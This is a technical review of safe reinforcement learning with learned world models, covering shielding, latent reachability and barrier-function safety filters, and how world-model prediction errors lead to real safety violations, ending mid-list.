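Two steps of look-ahead are enough for an agent that can stop immediately, but an agent that can't may need more. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a robot in a grid where a conveyor belt leads to a pool of acid. With a look-ahead of two squares, the robot steps onto the belt because the acid is still out of range, and then it can't get off. A longer rollout would reveal the danger, but it needs more computation and gives the model's errors more time to build up.

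Approximate model-based shielding adds safety critics to estimate the cost beyond the end of the rollout if the agent keeps following the task policy, which is trained for reward. Once the critics have learned that the belt leads to the acid, the shield can identify the belt itself as dangerous. The rollouts last H = 15 steps, and the critics are meant to extend the look-ahead to T = 30 steps, about two seconds of play in an Atari game.

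Instead of a classifier, the method uses a cost predictor trained to output 0 in safe states and a fixed number C in violations. For each rollout, the shield computes

K = Σ (t = 1 to H − 1) γᵗ⁻¹ ĉₜ + min{V₁(ŝ_H), V₂(ŝ_H)}

where ĉₜ is the predicted cost at step t, ŝ_H is the last imagined state, and V₁ and V₂ are two critics. The shield uses the lower estimate because critics tend to overestimate cost, which would make it too cautious. Training also treats a violation as the end of the episode, so that a critic's estimate shouldn't exceed C.

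A rollout counts as unsafe if its discounted cost K is at least γᵀ⁻¹C. A violation at any of the first T steps adds at least this much to K, so if the predicted costs are exact, a lower K means that no violation occurred in those steps. In the later driving experiments, C is 10 and γ is 0.997, so the threshold is about 9.17.

This rule works less well with a critic, because a critic estimates an average. Suppose every rollout ends with the robot heading for the box, and the task policy would hit it soon afterwards in 60% of cases. An accurate critic would output roughly 6, which is below 9.17, so the shield would count every rollout as safe and estimate the probability of a violation at zero. The critics therefore help most when a violation is almost certain, as it is on the conveyor belt. The cost predictor has the same problem with averages if it outputs 5 for a state because half of the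 similar states in its training data were violations.

### A stricter test and a learned backup

Goodall and Belardinelli used m = 512 rollouts per check, compared with 20 in latent shielding's grid world. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the unsafe share of m independent samples is likely to be from the true probability:

P(error ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2me²)

For 512 rollouts and an error of 0.09, the right-hand side is about 0.0005, although Goodall and Belardinelli state a looser figure of roughly 0.1 for their settings. For 20 rollouts it is greater than 1, so the inequality gives no guarantee. Their proof assumes that the samples come from the true dynamics. When the samples come from a learned model, the inequality limits only the estimate's distance from the probability under that model, and extending the result to the environment requires a bound on the model's error.

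The shield is meant to keep the probability of a violation over the next 30 steps at or below 0.1. To allow for sampling error, it accepts an action only if at least 99% of the rollouts are safe (1 − 0.1 + 0.09), which means at most five unsafe rollouts out of 512. The margin nearly eliminates the risk of accepting an action with a 30% violation probability in the model, but an action with a 2% violation probability, well within the limit, would also fail the check about 94% of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this choice can make the agent too conservative. Subtracting the 0.09 instead of adding it would let some dangerous actions through.

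When an action fails the shield's check, a separate safe policy takes over. It learns from imagined rollouts, like the task policy, but is trained only to minimise predicted cost. This is a better backup than a random action, and it works even when there are too many possible actions to try one by one. However, the shield doesn't check whether the safe policy can avoid the violation from the current state. If a robot is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time, the shield will detect the danger but fail to prevent the collision.

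### Results on Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli compared DreamerV2 with and without this shield in two Atari games. In *Assault*, a violation occurs when an enemy laser hits the player or the player's weapon overheats. In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine and must avoid hits, manage its oxygen and follow rules about when to surface.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
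|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Over 40 million frames of training, the shield prevented about a quarter of the violations in *Assault* and more than two thirds in *Seaquest*, without latent shielding's extra punishment or delayed start. But the shielded *Seaquest* agent still committed about one violation every 8,000 frames. Its best score was also 38% lower, although Goodall and Belardinelli describe the reward curves as comparable. They call the results preliminary. They trained for a fifth of the usual number of frames and trained only one agent per setting, so part of the difference could be chance.

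### When two policies fight for control

The follow-up paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, moved the method to DreamerV3 and to simulated robots that drive using camera images. The plain version gave highly variable returns. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the two policies repeatedly took control from each other. The task policy steers along the shortest route, which crosses a hazard. The shield brakes, then the task policy takes over again and steers back towards the hazard. The robot stays safe but never takes the longer route around the hazard.

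Their solution was to teach the task policy about cost as well. The simplest version adds a penalty critic, which estimates future cost, and subtracts this estimate from the return the policy is trained to maximise. Two more elaborate versions also give less weight to reward from unsafe behaviour. One does this for actions that worsen the safe policy's prospects, and the other for whole imagined rollouts that contain a violation.

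The baseline was DreamerV3 with an adaptive Lagrangian penalty and no shield, which is similar to SafeDreamer's approach. The table compares it with the version that uses the simple penalty critic. Violations are again totals for all of training, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| Task | Training frames | Violations, shield | Violations, Lagrangian | Return, shield | Return, Lagrangian |
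|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.32 | 19.15 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.64 | 15.78 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.87 | 11.23 |

The shielded agents committed between 43% and 63% fewer violations but earned less reward on every task. The drop in reward ranged from about 10% on the easier goal task to about a third on the harder one. The two elaborate versions performed similarly over these training lengths. In a longer run of 10 million frames on PointGoal1, the agent with the simple penalty critic appeared to become unstable, while the others remained more stable.

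These results are stronger than those on Atari, but the agents still broke the rule often. On PointGoal1, they committed 9,354 violations in a million frames, or about nine per 1,000-frame episode. Many of these may have come early in training, before the shield had learned to recognize hazards, and the totals don't show how the fully trained agents would perform. The shielded agents also had a different cost penalty, so measuring how much the shield adds would require comparing them with an agent that has the same penalty critic and no shield.

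If a classical shield uses a correct abstraction, the system's safety depends only on the shield, not on the policy it supervises. The paper argues that this is true of shielded systems in general. But its own shield consists of a model, a cost predictor, critics and a backup policy that are all learned, and the task policy needed its own safety training before the system worked well.

### Asking whether the robot can still recover

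In approximate model-based shielding, the imagined rollouts follow the task policy. Suppose this policy would hit the box in twelve steps, but the robot needs only three steps to brake. The shield intervenes now, although the robot could still brake later. *RECREG* instead checks what would happen if the robot took the proposed action once and then switched to the safe policy. It allows the action if the safe policy is likely to avoid a violation from there, so the robot can keep driving as long as it could still stop. This gives the task policy more freedom but leaves a smaller margin for error, because a mistake in the predicted braking distance matters most just before the last chance to brake.

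Most of the paper concerns environments with a small, finite number of states, but one version of the method uses DreamerV3 and learns from pixels. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on *Seaquest* with rules that depend on past events. One rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single image can't show whether the agent is about to break this rule, so the RSSM's memory has to track how much time has passed. Over five runs, they report a low violation rate and higher returns than with approximate model-based shielding or a Lagrangian penalty. Another rule covers oxygen, hits and surfacing with a diver. Unconstrained DreamerV3 also had a low violation rate for that rule, because following it is good play, so this test provides little evidence about the shield's effect.

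RECREG also accounts for how the risk permitted at each check adds up over a whole episode. It starts from a limit for the whole episode and divides it among the steps. Under a fixed limit of 10% per 30 steps, the probability of at least one violation in an episode of 1,000 steps could reach about 97% if each of the 33 periods carried the full permitted risk.

Sampling makes such a limit hard to enforce. If the operator allows a 1% risk over 1,000 steps and divides it equally, each step may add only 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that an action meets this limit even inside the model, the shield would need about 300,000 rollouts without a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli call equal division too conservative in most cases. They suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each step from the remaining risk budget, which leaves more for later steps. A designer can also choose each step's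 threshold by trial and error, but then the formal guarantee for the episode no longer applies.

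## How are reachability and barrier filters trained in a latent space?

RECREG's shield checks whether one particular safe policy could still recover after an action. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, checks this for the best possible policy. It gives every state a value equal to the smallest safety margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on. A latent safety filter learns this value over latent states and checks it before each action. The look-ahead takes place during training, so the filter doesn't need hundreds of imagined rollouts while the robot drives.

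### The worst margin ahead

The method starts from a margin l(z), which is positive while the safety rule holds and negative during a violation. For the camera robot, it could be the clearance to the box. *CrossSafe* (2026), which extends latent safety filters to different robot bodies, gives the standard definition of the value V. Each policy has a lowest margin over all future time, and V is the highest of these. A cost critic adds up costs, but V depends only on the worst moment, such as a collision, regardless of the clearance before and after it.

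The safety Bellman equation computes V one step at a time:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that follows action a. The worst margin is either the current one or a later one, and the agent picks the action that makes the worst later margin as large as possible.

In an example chain of four latent states, the margin is measured in units of 10 centimetres and contact counts as −1. In the first two states, braking holds the robot where it is. In the third, it is moving too fast to stop.

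| Latent state | Situation | l | Next state | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 30 cm from the box | 3 | z₁ (brake) or z₂ (drive) | 3 |
| z₂ | 20 cm from the box | 2 | z₂ (brake) or z₃ (drive) | 2 |
| z₃ | 10 cm away, too fast to stop | 1 | z₄ (either action) | −1 |
| z₄ | touching the box | −1 | z₄ (either action) | −1 |

The calculation runs backwards from the box. In z₄ the robot is stuck, so V(z₄) = −1. From z₃ both actions lead to z₄, so V(z₃) = min{1, −1} = −1. In z₂ the robot can brake forever and keep a margin of 2, while driving on leads to a value of −1. Braking is better, so V(z₂) = min{2, 2} = 2. By the same reasoning, V(z₁) = 3.

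At z₃, the margin is still positive, so a safety classifier would correctly label the state safe, but the value is negative because a collision is now unavoidable. A filter that checks V does not let the robot drive on from z₂, the last state where intervening can prevent the collision.

### Why the learned version uses a discount

A learning algorithm can't always recover V from this equation. Braking in z₂ leads back to z₂, so the equation there becomes V(z₂) = min{2, max{V(z₂), −1}}. Every number from −1 to 2 satisfies it, so the equation doesn't correct an initial guess of −0.5.

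Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted form that removes this ambiguity:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. Updating any two guesses for V with this equation shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so the equation has only one solution. With γ = 0.9, V(z₂) is exactly 2, and V(z₃) becomes 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−1) = −0.8. The other two values stay the same.

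The discount also changes what V means. Suppose the robot is sliding down a ramp it can't leave, and its margin is 1 at every step until it hits the box n steps later, when the margin becomes −1. The undiscounted value is −1 throughout, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive when the collision is at least seven steps away, so the filter would treat the robot as safe even though it can't avoid the collision. With γ = 0.995, the same mistake occurs only when the collision is at least 139 steps away. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted forms for altering the original meaning, and *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount ad hoc. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, but the equation being learned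 then approaches the original one, with its ambiguity.

### What the classical method proves

In classical reachability, the engineer supplies the equations of motion, limits on the disturbance and the set of failure states, and nothing is learned. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as a game between a controller and a disturbance. In its example, failure means two aircraft coming within five miles of each other horizontally. The controller steers the first aircraft away from failure, and the disturbance player steers the second towards it. The disturbance player can react instantly to the controller's choice, so the result covers the worst case.

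The solution consists of a safe set and a controller. If the system starts in the safe set and uses this controller, it stays there under any disturbance within the allowed limits.

The usual method computes V on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. A grid is infeasible for a latent state of several hundred numbers, so latent safety filters approximate V with reinforcement learning.

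### From labelled images to a filter

Some failures are also hard to define with equations. A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets shouldn't spill them, but the position of every sweet in a soft bag is hard to model. A person can easily see in a picture whether any have fallen out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built the original latent safety filter on this observation. They train it in three stages:

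1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions.
2. A person labels recorded images as failures or not, and the encoder turns these images into latent states. A safety classifier l learns to give positive scores to the safe ones and negative scores to the failures.
3. A critic learns V from imagined rollouts, using l as the margin and the discounted Bellman equation as the training target. A backup policy learns to choose the action with the highest value.

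The filter then works with any task policy, including a person with a remote control. If the value is above the threshold, the robot carries out the task policy's action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. This rule is called least restrictive because it does not override the task policy until the last moment.

Like VLM-SAFE, the filter trains without new collisions but needs recordings that include failures.

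### How well the original filter worked

The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its state has only three numbers, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy could compute the exact answer on a grid. They trained an RSSM on 2,000 drives with random steering, then compared the latent filter with one that learned from the true state and the true dynamics. The latent filter had an F1 score of 0.982, and they describe its performance as comparable to that of the filter with access to the true state. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

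They also let each backup policy drive from 250 starting states that the exact solution classified as safe. Both policies should have avoided the obstacle every time, but the latent policy did so in 240 cases and the policy with the true state in 246. Since the second policy had no model error, its four collisions must come from approximating the value function and policy. In a later repetition of this comparison with a single fixed obstacle, the success rates were lower, at 90.8% for the latent filter and 96.0% for the one with the true state.

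In the second test, a simulated Franka arm had to pick up a green block without knocking over red ones. The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent that had already received penalties for violations during training. Adding the filter reduced the share of runs with a violation from 36% to 20%.

The third test used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles, with one camera on the wrist and one in front. The world model was DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained image network extracts from each picture. The arm spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The 63.6% reduction reported in the paper is relative to the unfiltered rate. With only 15 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the filtered spill rate extends from about 8% to 55%.

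The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but the paper reports failures with M&Ms. The researchers write on the project page for *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) that the method "does not ensure safety in all cases". They attribute some failures in simulation to wrong predictions by the world model, and many real spills to sweets that the cameras couldn't see.

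### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A switching filter can prevent a spill by stopping the task. If the arm pulls the bag up at a bad angle, the backup policy pushes it back down, the task policy pulls again, and the bag never leaves the table. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) adapts control barrier functions to latent states in a method called LatentCBF.

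A barrier function B is positive only in states that are not failures, and every state must offer some action for which

B(z′) ≥ αB(z)

with α at least 0 and below 1. With α = 0.9 and a current value of 2, the next value must be at least 1.8 and the one after that at least 1.62. The value can shrink towards zero but can't cross it, so the system never enters a failure state. An exact V meets this condition wherever it is positive, because the best action never lowers it.

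From the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter then picks the one closest to the task policy's choice. Suppose the camera robot is in a state with value 2. Driving straight would lower the value to 1.5, and a slight turn would lower it to 1.85. With α = 0.9, the filter chooses the slight turn. A switching filter would let the robot drive straight until the value was almost zero and then give the backup policy full control.

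Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that the original training method produces a poor barrier for two reasons. The first is that the margin comes from a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, which tends to give nearly the same high score to every safe image. If the margins in the four-state chain were 1, 1, 1 and −1, V would be 1 in both z₁ and z₂ and −1 in z₃. A barrier filter in z₁ could not distinguish braking from driving towards the box.

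They add a gradient penalty, which limits how steeply l can change between safe and failed latent states. The penalty uses the same labels as before. In a simulated driving task, it reduced the largest single-step change in l from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate.

They support this remedy with a theorem about the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope a function can have. If L_l is the constant of the margin and L_f that of the dynamics, the constant of V satisfies

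L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }

provided that γL_f < 1. They conclude that smooth values require smooth margins, but an upper bound shows only that smooth margins are sufficient. The condition is also strict. At their discount of 0.995, L_f has to be below about 1.005, so two nearby states may hardly move apart in one step. They acknowledge that latent dynamics may not satisfy this, especially when objects touch.

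The other problem is the critic's training data. In the original method, the critic learns from actions that the backup policy chose, such as leaving the bag on the table. A barrier filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions, such as lifting the bag, which are rare in that data. LatentCBF therefore takes half of its imagined rollouts from a task policy. All the rollouts last only eight steps, because the model's predictions get worse over longer ones.

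In the driving task, the car avoided both obstacles in 41% of runs without a filter and in all 100 runs with LatentCBF. LatentCBF's corrections averaged 1.1 in size, compared with 2.0 for a switching filter that used the same smooth margin, which is the 45% improvement reported in the paper. The older method, a switching filter with the original margin, kept the car safe in 97% of runs. Its corrections averaged 1.5, so LatentCBF's improvement over it is about 27%.

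The hardware test again used a bag of Skittles. The task policy was trained on both good and bad demonstrations. Each filter was tested in 20 runs from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier without gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

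The switching filter turned every spill into a stalled run, while LatentCBF turned most of them into successes. In a separate test with a fixed lifting motion, the version whose critic wasn't trained on task actions spilled in 20% of trials, so both changes seem to matter.

Zero spills in 60 runs is good evidence that the filters work in this setting, but the true spill rate for this mix of starting positions could still be as high as about 5%. The original switching filter spilled in four of 15 runs on a similar task. The two experiments used different training data and task policies, so the spill rate in one can't be assumed to hold in the other.

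LatentCBF is also fast enough to run on a real robot arm. Its critic estimates the value after an action without running the world model, and can check 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the next latent state with the world model took about 115 milliseconds for 30 actions, and trying 50 exhausted the graphics card's memory.

### Choosing the constraint at run time

Both filters learn one fixed safety rule. If the operator of the camera robot wants it to avoid a rug as well as the box, someone has to label more images and retrain the filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify the failure with a picture. For example, the user can show the robot a picture of sweets in the left corner of a table to indicate that it shouldn't sweep them there.

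AnySafe replaces the classifier with a measure of similarity. A small network, the projector, maps the current latent state and the encoded constraint image to two vectors. The margin is minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it falls as they become more similar. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so one value function learns to handle many constraints.

The system also needs a threshold δ for deciding what counts as too similar. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal calibration on pairs of images that count as the same failure. With an error rate of 0.5%, a new pair of this kind will fall within the threshold with a probability of at least 99.5%. The filter then applies δ to the learned value function V, which they did not calibrate, and they assume that its errors are small.

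AnySafe's simulation results suggest otherwise. With the threshold calibrated at 99.5%, its value function classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle and 48% for AnySafe without the projector. The calibration covers only recognising a collision in an image, which is easier than recognising that a collision has become unavoidable. AnySafe's backup policy avoided the obstacle from 92.4% of safe starting states, slightly more often than the fixed filter's.

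A person used a real Franka arm to sweep sweets towards regions that the constraint pictures marked as forbidden. Across 30 replayed sequences, fewer than 2% of states came closer to a failure picture than the threshold allowed. When a new region lay between two that older filters had learned separately, only AnySafe detected the danger. AnySafe still requires detailed similarity labels, and the researchers claim adaptation only to images like those in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets the user state the constraint in words.

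### Which premises fail

The classical proof depends on three premises, and a latent safety filter replaces each of them with something learned.

| Premise | Classical reachability | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Known equations and limits on disturbances | A world model trained on recordings |
| Failure set | Supplied by the designer | A classifier or similarity measure trained on labels |
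| Value function | Solved numerically on a grid | Approximated by reinforcement learning |

An error in any row can cause a violation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in the model spread into the value function, and that errors in the classifier do too, because the critic trains on the classifier's scores. The critic may be wrong even when the dynamics and failure set are right, as shown by the four collisions of the policy that had access to the true state.

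With a random model such as an RSSM, the latent version also averages V over the possible next states instead of using the worst case, which is the lowest value. Suppose braking brings the robot to a permanent stop with a value of 2 nine times out of ten, and the robot slides into the box with a value of −1 the other time. The average is 1.7, so the filter allows the robot to rely on its brakes. Classical reachability would use −1 if the slide were within the limits on the disturbance.

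If V were exact and undiscounted and the world model were deterministic, a positive value would guarantee, within the model, that the backup policy never reaches a latent state that l labels as a failure. The trained filters only approximate that guarantee, because reinforcement learning provides no proof that the learned V is exact. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on learned components rules out formal guarantees.

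None of these filters supports a conditional guarantee about the environment, because none includes a bound on the model's error or a margin large enough to ensure that the latent barrier holds in the true system. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) extends the filter to avoid predictions with high epistemic uncertainty. AnySafe's calibrated statement is about image similarity and doesn't limit the probability of a violation. The operator of the real arm therefore has only the measured spill rates, which apply to the bags, starting positions and task policies tested.

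## How do world-model errors become real violations?

Nakamura and colleagues counted four spills in 15 filtered runs, which measures how often the filter failed but doesn't identify the component at fault. A wrong prediction does no harm unless it changes an action. If the camera robot's world model gets the wallpaper wrong, the robot drives the same way. If the model places the box 5 centimetres too far away, the robot is still safe in the middle of the room but may brake too late near the box. *Towards Safe World Models* calls an error decision-critical when it changes a comparison that safety depends on, such as whether a plan passes the safety check. Such an error can start in the encoder, the dynamics or the safety classifier, and the planner can then make it worse because its search favours plans that the model overrates.

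### The encoder misreads the image

An encoder may map an unfamiliar scene to a familiar one from its training data. Hansen and Wang (2026) call this perceptual hallucination in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They studied it in a 350-million-parameter model based on Dreamer 4, a later Dreamer design that predicts compressed video frames with a transformer. In their example, the model's reconstruction of a maze it has never seen has the agent and the goal in the right places, but the walls come from a maze in its training data.

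Reconstruction quality was 38.3 decibels (higher is better) on ten tasks from the training set and 17.3 on ten new ones, where the squared pixel error was roughly a hundred times as large. Wan 2.1, an image compressor pretrained on far more data, reached 36.6 decibels on the new tasks.

A perceptual error exists before the imagined rollout begins, so a shorter rollout doesn't remove it. New images may not remove it either. If the encoder places a box where a similar one stood in the training room, it can make the same mistake with the next image, and the robot will follow a route that suits the training room rather than the room it is in.

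### Small dynamics errors compound

Errors also build up over an imagined rollout, even when it starts from a correct latent state. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) measured this growth in DINO-WM on a simulated navigation task called Wall. The average error in the latent state was 1.77 after one step, 2.37 after five and 2.83 after nine. In a maze task, the imagined agent had drifted by step 17 to a part of the maze that the real agent never visited, though the decoded images still looked plausible.

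*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* shows how such errors affect predicted cost. The gap between imagined and real cost is exactly the sum of two kinds of error over the imagined steps: errors in the cost of the current state, and errors in the next state, weighted by their effect on the remaining cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 14 imagined steps, the gap is at most

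13.1 ε_c + 83.2 c_max ε_P

where ε_c bounds the error of the cost predictor, ε_P bounds the error in the transition probabilities, and c_max is the largest cost per step. If c_max is 1, a cost-predictor error of 0.01 contributes at most 0.13, while a transition error of 0.01 can contribute up to 0.83. A wrong transition matters more because it affects the cost of every later step.

Hansen and Wang identify two ways the dynamics fail. In the first, the prediction hardly depends on the action. To test for this, they shuffle the actions among examples and check whether the prediction error rises. If the error barely rises, the camera robot's model would predict nearly the same future for braking and accelerating, and a safety check could not tell the two apart. In the second, called scene divergence, the rollout contains a physically impossible event, such as a ball in *Pong* jumping back into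 play after a point. A box could likewise disappear from an imagined room. The dynamics can also fit the training data but be wrong for the floor the robot is on now, as happens when the car in *When World Models Lie* reaches a slippery patch.

### The safety classifier has seen too few failures

Even when the rollout correctly predicts contact with the box, the safety classifier may label that contact harmless. Seo and colleagues assume that every time step in the recordings has a failure label, but complete labels don't help with kinds of failure missing from the recordings. If 1% of all collisions involve the robot's rear corner, a set of recordings with 50 independent collisions has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of including none of that kind. The classifier would then have to generalize from other collisions to detect one involving the rear corner.

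High accuracy can hide this problem. If 50 images out of 100,000 show contact, a classifier that labels every image safe is 99.95% accurate.

More data would help, but the missing data is about accidents, which the agent is supposed to avoid. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes this as a fundamental conflict in safe exploration. The classifier must also classify imagined states, which may differ from any state inferred from a real image. *Towards Safe World Models* cites work on the same problem in reward predictors, which can predict the wrong reward for the faulty states that a learned model generates.

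### The planner selects plans that the model overrates

A planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best prediction, which gives it many chances to find a mistake. Suppose the camera robot considers ten safe plans that go around the box and ten dangerous plans that cut the corner. The model recognises every safe plan, and it misses each danger independently with a probability of 0.05. The probability that at least one dangerous plan looks safe is

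1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Cutting the corner is faster, so the dangerous plans have higher predicted reward. The planner therefore picks a dangerous plan whenever one passes the check, which happens in 40% of its decisions. If it chose at random among the plans that pass, its choice would be dangerous about 4% of the time. To bring the 40% down to 1%, the model's miss rate would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.001.

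The result depends on both assumptions. If the ten dangerous plans were nearly identical, the model would tend to miss all of them or none, and the probability would stay close to 0.05. If the dangerous plans had lower rewards than the safe ones, the planner would not choose them even when they passed the safety check. But designers add a safety constraint largely because dangerous plans sometimes have higher rewards.

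The best of many noisy estimates tends to be too optimistic, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this to visual world models. If the errors in predicted cost are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the plans' true costs differ little, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), where N is the number of plans. This gives 2.1σ for ten plans and 4.3σ for the 9,000 that their planner evaluates. The derivation assumes a fixed list of plans, which a cross-entropy search doesn't have, so Jia and colleagues treat the formula as a prediction to test, not a guarantee. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that the search can also move away from the actions and rollouts in the training data.

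*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling as the plans got worse. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this failure rate was between 14% and 68% in seven cases and at most 8% in the other six.

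The predictions gave almost no warning of failure. Tian and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan above a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Penalizing plans whose actions differed from those a small network inferred from the predicted states worked better, raising success on Wall from 39% to 76%. Part of the problem on Wall came from training data in which the recorded positions didn't match the images.

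*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested a planner with a small search budget in a maze. The planner reached the goal in 62% of episodes when it followed a single plan and in 90% when it replanned from new images. The study measured missed goals, not safety violations. A robot that misses its charging dock can try again, but one that has hit a box can't undo the collision. A high success rate with replanning can therefore hide plan choices that would be dangerous near a hazard.

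Agents that don't search have a similar problem, because training a policy on imagined rollouts also favours actions that the model overrates. The policy can keep this bias after training. *When World Models Lie* notes that in a latent safety filter, an optimistic model makes the safety value overconfident and delays the intervention.

### Predicting where the model will fail

Hansen and Wang argue that all of the hallucinations they describe come mainly from gaps in the training data. To test this, they built a dataset with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. They also developed three warning signals that require no labels:

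- **Round-trip error:** decode a predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how much the latent state changes.
- **Instability:** the model produces each prediction by refining noise over several steps, so measure how much the prediction still moves in the later steps.
- **Spread between seeds:** repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure how much the results differ.

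Fast scenes increase all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion in the task. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. The signals detected ignored actions with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, and scene divergence (defined as a rollout no better than repeating the last frame) with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. But the amount of motion alone scored 0.93 on scene divergence, so the signals added little there. The number of training frames per task scored only 0.60 and 0.53 on the two problems. This count is a crude measure of coverage, but the result suggests that simply recording more frames of a task may not help much.

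The researchers first tried to reduce hallucination by sampling the existing data equally across tasks instead of across frames, which improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels. They then collected 50 new trajectories for each of ten unseen tasks and fine-tuned the model on these trajectories. In the curiosity method, the agent seeks out situations with a high round-trip error. The score below measures, from 0 to 1, how well a planner performs with the resulting model.

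| Data for fine-tuning | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All combined | 0.390 |

Data collected through curiosity closed a little more than half of the gap between no new data and expert data, while data from random actions made planning worse. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences may be noise. The experiments show a reduction in hallucination, whereas the title describes it as preventable. The experiments also don't measure safety violations. Collecting data through curiosity with a real robot would mean sending it where the model's predictions are least reliable, which could cause the collisions the model is supposed to prevent.

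### Finding the error in the image

A warning about a whole prediction doesn't show whether the error concerns the box or the wallpaper. MEND, the method of Alrasheed and colleagues, can help locate the error because DINO-WM's latent state has 196 parts, one for each image patch. Using real transitions, they add noise to the true next latent state and train a separate network to predict the direction each part must move to become valid again. When the network receives a prediction from the world model, a large suggested movement marks a suspicious patch, and the total movement indicates whether the whole prediction is wrong.

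MEND located wrong patches with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.71 on Wall and 0.87 in the maze, where random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect method scores 1. It was less consistent at detecting whether a prediction was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 in the maze. The errors were concentrated, with the most suspicious fifth of the patches containing about a third of the error after one step and more than 80% deep into a rollout.

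MEND checks whether any action could lead from the current state to the predicted one, so it can miss dangerous errors about the action the robot actually takes. Suppose the robot brakes gently and hits the box, while the model predicts that it stops in time. Hard braking would have stopped it, so the predicted state is reachable and may pass the check. Alrasheed and colleagues also tested a detector that checks whether the prediction matches the action, but it scored 0.49, no better than chance.

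The same network can nudge a prediction towards a valid state. This correction reduced the one-step error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% in the maze. The paper does not test whether it improves an agent's actions.

### Tracing a violation to the model

*Towards Safe World Models* attributes a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and notes that a collision alone doesn't identify that stage. An engineer with a recording of the collision can narrow it down:

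1. Compare the predicted cost of the actions with the real cost. If the model predicted the contact and the robot acted anyway, look for the cause in the planner, the budget or the backup policy.
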